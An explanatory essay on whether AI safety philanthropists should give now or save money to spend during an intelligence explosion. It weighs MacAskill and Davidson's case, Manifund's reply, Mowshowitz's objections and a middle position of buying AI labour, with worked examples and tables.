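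### The case for waiting

MacAskill thinks that anyone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect extraordinary investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that markets don't seem to have priced this in. Growth of that size over five years would require returns of 58% to 151% a year. AI shares have sometimes done that well, but they have also crashed while AI was improving quickly. A Manifund reader objected that anyone who could easily get such returns should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

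If the returns arrive, waiting can be worthwhile even if each later dollar does much less good. Suppose money grows tenfold, and there is a 50% chance that it survives and the donor can still use it. A later dollar then needs to do only 20% as much good as a dollar now. If money grows a hundredfold with the same 50% chance, 2% is enough. A 10% chance of a hundredfold gain and a 90% chance of losing everything also average out to a tenfold return, but a donor who took that bet would probably have nothing left to give.

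Unlike Dickens's 2026 model, MacAskill also doesn't treat AGI's arrival as a deadline for spending. People may still have important decisions to make while AI is transforming the world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to deal in quick succession with new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, races for resources in space and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

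Donors could help with these problems only if they acted fast. If the intelligence explosion lasted a year, a funder that takes six months to answer applications could complete only two rounds of grants. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warned that people can't always leave the problems to later AI systems, because some problems arise early and some chances to act close early. That is a reason to fund some of the work now.

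Hiring is one of the main limits on what AI safety donors can fund today. MacAskill and Davidson expect this limit to disappear once AI can fully substitute for human workers. A research group that would need years to recruit and train a hundred people could then start a hundred AI researchers on the same day, if it could pay for the computing.

Some jobs would still need people. The economist Alex Imas told Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that services will stay scarce if part of their value comes from a human being involved. In AI safety, such services might include testifying to a legislature or negotiating a treaty.

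MacAskill and Davidson also expect research to become cheap compared with goods such as land and raw materials when AI makes intellectual work abundant. They expect large institutions to adapt slowly, so faster donors could find what the episode calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". These donors could direct AI researchers to biodefence, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They could also pay for work in neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people.

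Donors could also use the money to share AI's benefits. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the danger that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Donors could pay for other people to have this advice too.

AI work could become cheap while AI companies still earn investors huge returns, if sales grow fast enough. The companies can't become a hundred times as valuable unless customers pay them a great deal. If the price of AI work falls to a tenth and customers buy a thousand times as much of it, revenue grows a hundredfold.

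The economist Tyler Cowen made a simpler argument about prices in the Taipei Times in 2024. If AI cuts the cost of fixing a problem from $10 billion to $5 billion over ten years, waiting is worth as much to a donor as earning an extra 7% a year on investments. Cowen applied this only to reversible problems. He thought AI made it more urgent to prevent permanent harm, such as lead poisoning in children, because they would otherwise have so much to look forward to. Human extinction would also be permanent, so the same reasoning favours paying early for work that could prevent it.

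### MacAskill and Davidson's own doubts

MacAskill worries that the whole argument might fail if donors can only learn to give well at scale through successive real-world trials. If a programme needs three successive year-long pilots, a million AI workers could design better pilots but would still need three years to run them. Faster analysis would not have revealed the later gains in Newark's schools any sooner.

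Some defences also take a long time to build. Denkenberger, who commented on Manifund's reply, mentioned growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wanted donors to fund this kind of resilience well before AGI, because he expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around the time AGI arrives.

MacAskill and Davidson also consider that other donors' new money might crowd out their own, that overspending might attract grifters or distort the field, and that a richer world might offer worse opportunities for charity. Each of these would make the saved money less valuable but would not rule out waiting.

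MacAskill thinks donors should still fund the good opportunities they can already see in the meantime, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He often rates early spending above both ordinary grants and investment if it will let the donor give more, faster and better during the explosion.

They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $100,000 can give it all to one good organisation this year without coming close to filling its budget. A shortage of staff and projects is a reason for a billionaire to wait, but it hardly affects a donor of that size.

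### Binding a fund to its purpose

A donor who saves for years may stop caring about the cause or find other uses for the money. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an older MacAskill paper says that donors who doubt their willpower and can't solve the problem with a donor-advised fund should perhaps give earlier, even if the money does less good.

Even with a donor-advised fund, a donor whose values change can send the money to a different cause. MacAskill and Davidson suggest the stronger safeguard of irrevocably handing control to independent foundations bound by a constitution. The constitution would state the fund's purpose, and neither the donor nor the donor's heirs could redirect the money.

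In October, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor went further in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), discussing why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to other people and why this might worry donors. An obvious worry is that the new trustees will make worse choices and the donor won't be able to replace them.

Like the terms of Franklin's trusts, a strict constitution can outlive its usefulness. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill cited a charity for poor Scottish migrants in London, which makes less sense four hundred years later. He concluded that charities need flexible aims. If a century's worth of technological change happened in a few years, a constitution could become outdated in that time, so it should probably fix the goal and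 leave the methods open. It should also say when to spend, because trustees who expect high returns could always find a reason to wait another year.

Under the payout rule for American private foundations, a foundation would spend MacAskill's whole 5% in the first year. Anyone following his figure would therefore need a vehicle without that rule, such as a donor-advised fund.

### Manifund's reply

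Manifund accepts that AI investments may do very well, but it expects total giving to grow even faster. Most future donors who expect rapid AI progress already have their money in AI, and many can't sell yet.

Manifund gives the example of a donor who could give $1 billion this year, half of all philanthropic funding, but waits until the money has grown to $10 billion. Meanwhile, $100 billion a year of other people's giving, also held in AI shares, has grown to $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion is now about 1% of the total. If a gift's impact is proportional to its share of total funding, waiting has reduced this donor's impact by 98%.

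To break even, the donor would need about fifty times as many good ways to spend money by then. MacAskill's argument depends on AI workers creating opportunities on roughly that scale.

The $100 billion figure also looks too high for AI safety. Berger forecast $40 billion a year in giving from AI fortunes across all causes. If AI safety gets $4 billion a year and that grows tenfold, a $10 billion gift would be a fifth of the total. Waiting would then reduce the donor's impact by 60%, and a two-and-a-half-fold increase in good projects would offset that.

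Manifund also argues that new organisations need calendar time to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of their own staff and of outsiders. Donors need practice too, and giving more now provides more results to learn from. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers are spending more this year so that the jump to much larger sums will be less abrupt.

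Manifund doubts that anyone can move quickly from small gifts to huge ones and still give well. It cites MacKenzie Scott as the classic example, though the evidence on her gifts is mixed.

MacAskill separates ordinary grants from spending that prepares donors for an intelligence explosion. Manifund thinks the two are quite similar, because a grant that starts an organisation today also gives donors an organisation to fund in five years. This may explain part of the gap between the figures of 5% and 30 to 50%.

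Manifund's other objection is that the proposal could put AI in charge. MacAskill suggests that a donor might eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI. Manifund replies that waiting until AI is more powerful and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather expand the use of AI for good now, while people still have some control. This objection is strongest for alignment research, where donors would be relying on AI that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy, and weaker for work that people can check, such as finding security flaws in software.

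Manifund also thinks donors can already spend far more than MacAskill suggests. It gives the example of the 2026 US election, which it expects to cost $20 billion, and argues that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. Charitable funds can't pay for campaigns, so this option is open only to donors who still hold the money personally. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, in which it has an obvious interest.

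### Whether the chance to help will have passed

Under Manifund's reply, Denkenberger quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible to help it go well. Mowshowitz expects saved money to have far less impact. By the time donors spend it, people may be dead or may have lost control of events. If things are going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to change the outcome will be gone. He accepts hedging across different possible futures, but he objects to investing in AI for later giving, partly because it may speed up the danger.

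His argument is strong for money that donors keep until the explosion is over, but MacAskill wants to spend most of it during the explosion. That requires a period when AI can do most of the work, people can still affect the outcome, and money is still scarce. A well-prepared donor could do a great deal if that period lasts three years, but most of the money may arrive too late if it lasts only three months.

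MacAskill and Mowshowitz also seem to disagree about what the money is for. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on a discussion forum, explained that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives could be far better than others. On that view, aiming for the best of them is worth much more than preventing extinction, and it may be easier to see how to do that once the explosion has begun. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, are about improving the futures in which people survive.

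An example shows how much depends on these two questions. A hypothetical donor with $1 billion rates a catastrophe at 0 points and an average future without one at 100. Granting the money now would remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe, so a 50% risk would become 49.5%. Saving it would not reduce that risk, but would improve the future if no catastrophe happens first.

| Chance of catastrophe before the money is spent | Improvement from saved money if there is no catastrophe | Expected gain from granting now | Expected gain from saving |
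|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 points | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The top two rows differ only in the chance of catastrophe, and that difference reverses the answer. With an improvement of 0.2 points, saving is better when that chance is below about 17%. In the bottom row, good futures differ so much that saved money can add ten times as many points, so saving is better even with a 50% chance of catastrophe.

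The example leaves out a possible benefit of each option. Saved money could still reduce the risk if the donor spent it early in the explosion, and grants made now could also improve the futures in which people survive, for instance by helping to prevent a coup. Denkenberger complained that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the episode. That is an important gap, because donors cannot settle the question by estimating investment returns without also estimating that risk.

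### Buying AI labour

A middle position that circulated among AI safety donors in 2026 is to spend more on nonprofits now and save most of the remaining money to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion. The savings would pay for computing power to run AI systems as researchers, and for their experiments. MacAskill and Taylor also discussed in October why this could be valuable.

The person who proposed the middle position estimated how much good an extra $1 million of today's money would do in each use. The estimates are in units of a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI takes over, or something equally good.

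| Use of the money | Estimated good per $1 million |
|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits before the explosion | 1.5 |
| AI labour, if the money grows as fast as the average AI safety donor's | 0.4 |
| AI labour, if the donor invests much better than that | About 1 |
| Control of resources in space after the explosion | 0.5 |

By these figures, nonprofits are still the best use of the next dollar, so donors are spending too slowly. But the same person thought that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, annual spending could rise from about $1.6 billion to $6 billion before AI labour became the better choice, or to only about $2.4 billion if donors invest very well.

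The person also put the total money available for AI safety at about $100 billion in today's terms. Spread over 2027 to 2029, the different views would then imply roughly these amounts:

| Position | Share of the money spent by the end of 2029 | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | 5% | $1.7 billion |
| Middle position | 7 to 18% | $2.4 to $6 billion |
| Manifund | 30 to 50% | $10 to $17 billion |

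If all donors followed MacAskill's figure, the field would spend about as much each year as it does now. Following Manifund's figure would require at least a fivefold increase, which would be very difficult because the field has too few grantmakers and founders.

The estimates behind the middle position are rough guesses, and some depend heavily on their assumptions. One is that $7 billion of today's money could fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives, assuming investments double each year while spending grows 1.6-fold. If investments grew 1.7-fold a year instead, the cost would be about $25 billion.

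Donors also might not be able to buy much AI labour when they wanted it. Frontier labs might keep their best models and computing power for their own research, or governments might take control of them. Even with access, donors would find some kinds of work easier to buy than others. In a paper listed by Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes running alignment experiments, theoretical work on what alignment should aim for, and making a particular AI system more aligned. An outside donor could pay for experiments, but would need a lab's cooperation to change the lab's own model. Theoretical work depends on judgement, so donors would find it hard to tell whether the AI had done it well.

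Donors could investigate some of this now at little cost. They could pay for small research projects done mostly by AI and have experts check the results, or ask labs what it would take to reserve computing power in advance. MacAskill often ranks this kind of preparation above both ordinary grants and investment, and Manifund would probably welcome it too.

### Money after superintelligence

Money left after the explosion would be useful only if property rights survived and there were still something worth buying. The middle position's estimate of 0.5 for resources in space assumes that a donor's share of the world's wealth grows 150-fold and that wealth can buy control of distant galaxies. Its author thought this probably wouldn't be possible, but included it because the stakes would be enormous if it were.

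Superintelligent AI might also reduce the need for philanthropy. In an April 2026 conversation with Wiblin, MacAskill discussed Davidson's idea that superintelligence might help people agree to jointly fund goals such as ending poverty. Many people care about such goals a little, but not enough to pay for them alone, and each would contribute if the others did. With such an agreement, poverty could end without large private donations, and money donors had saved to fight it would need another use.
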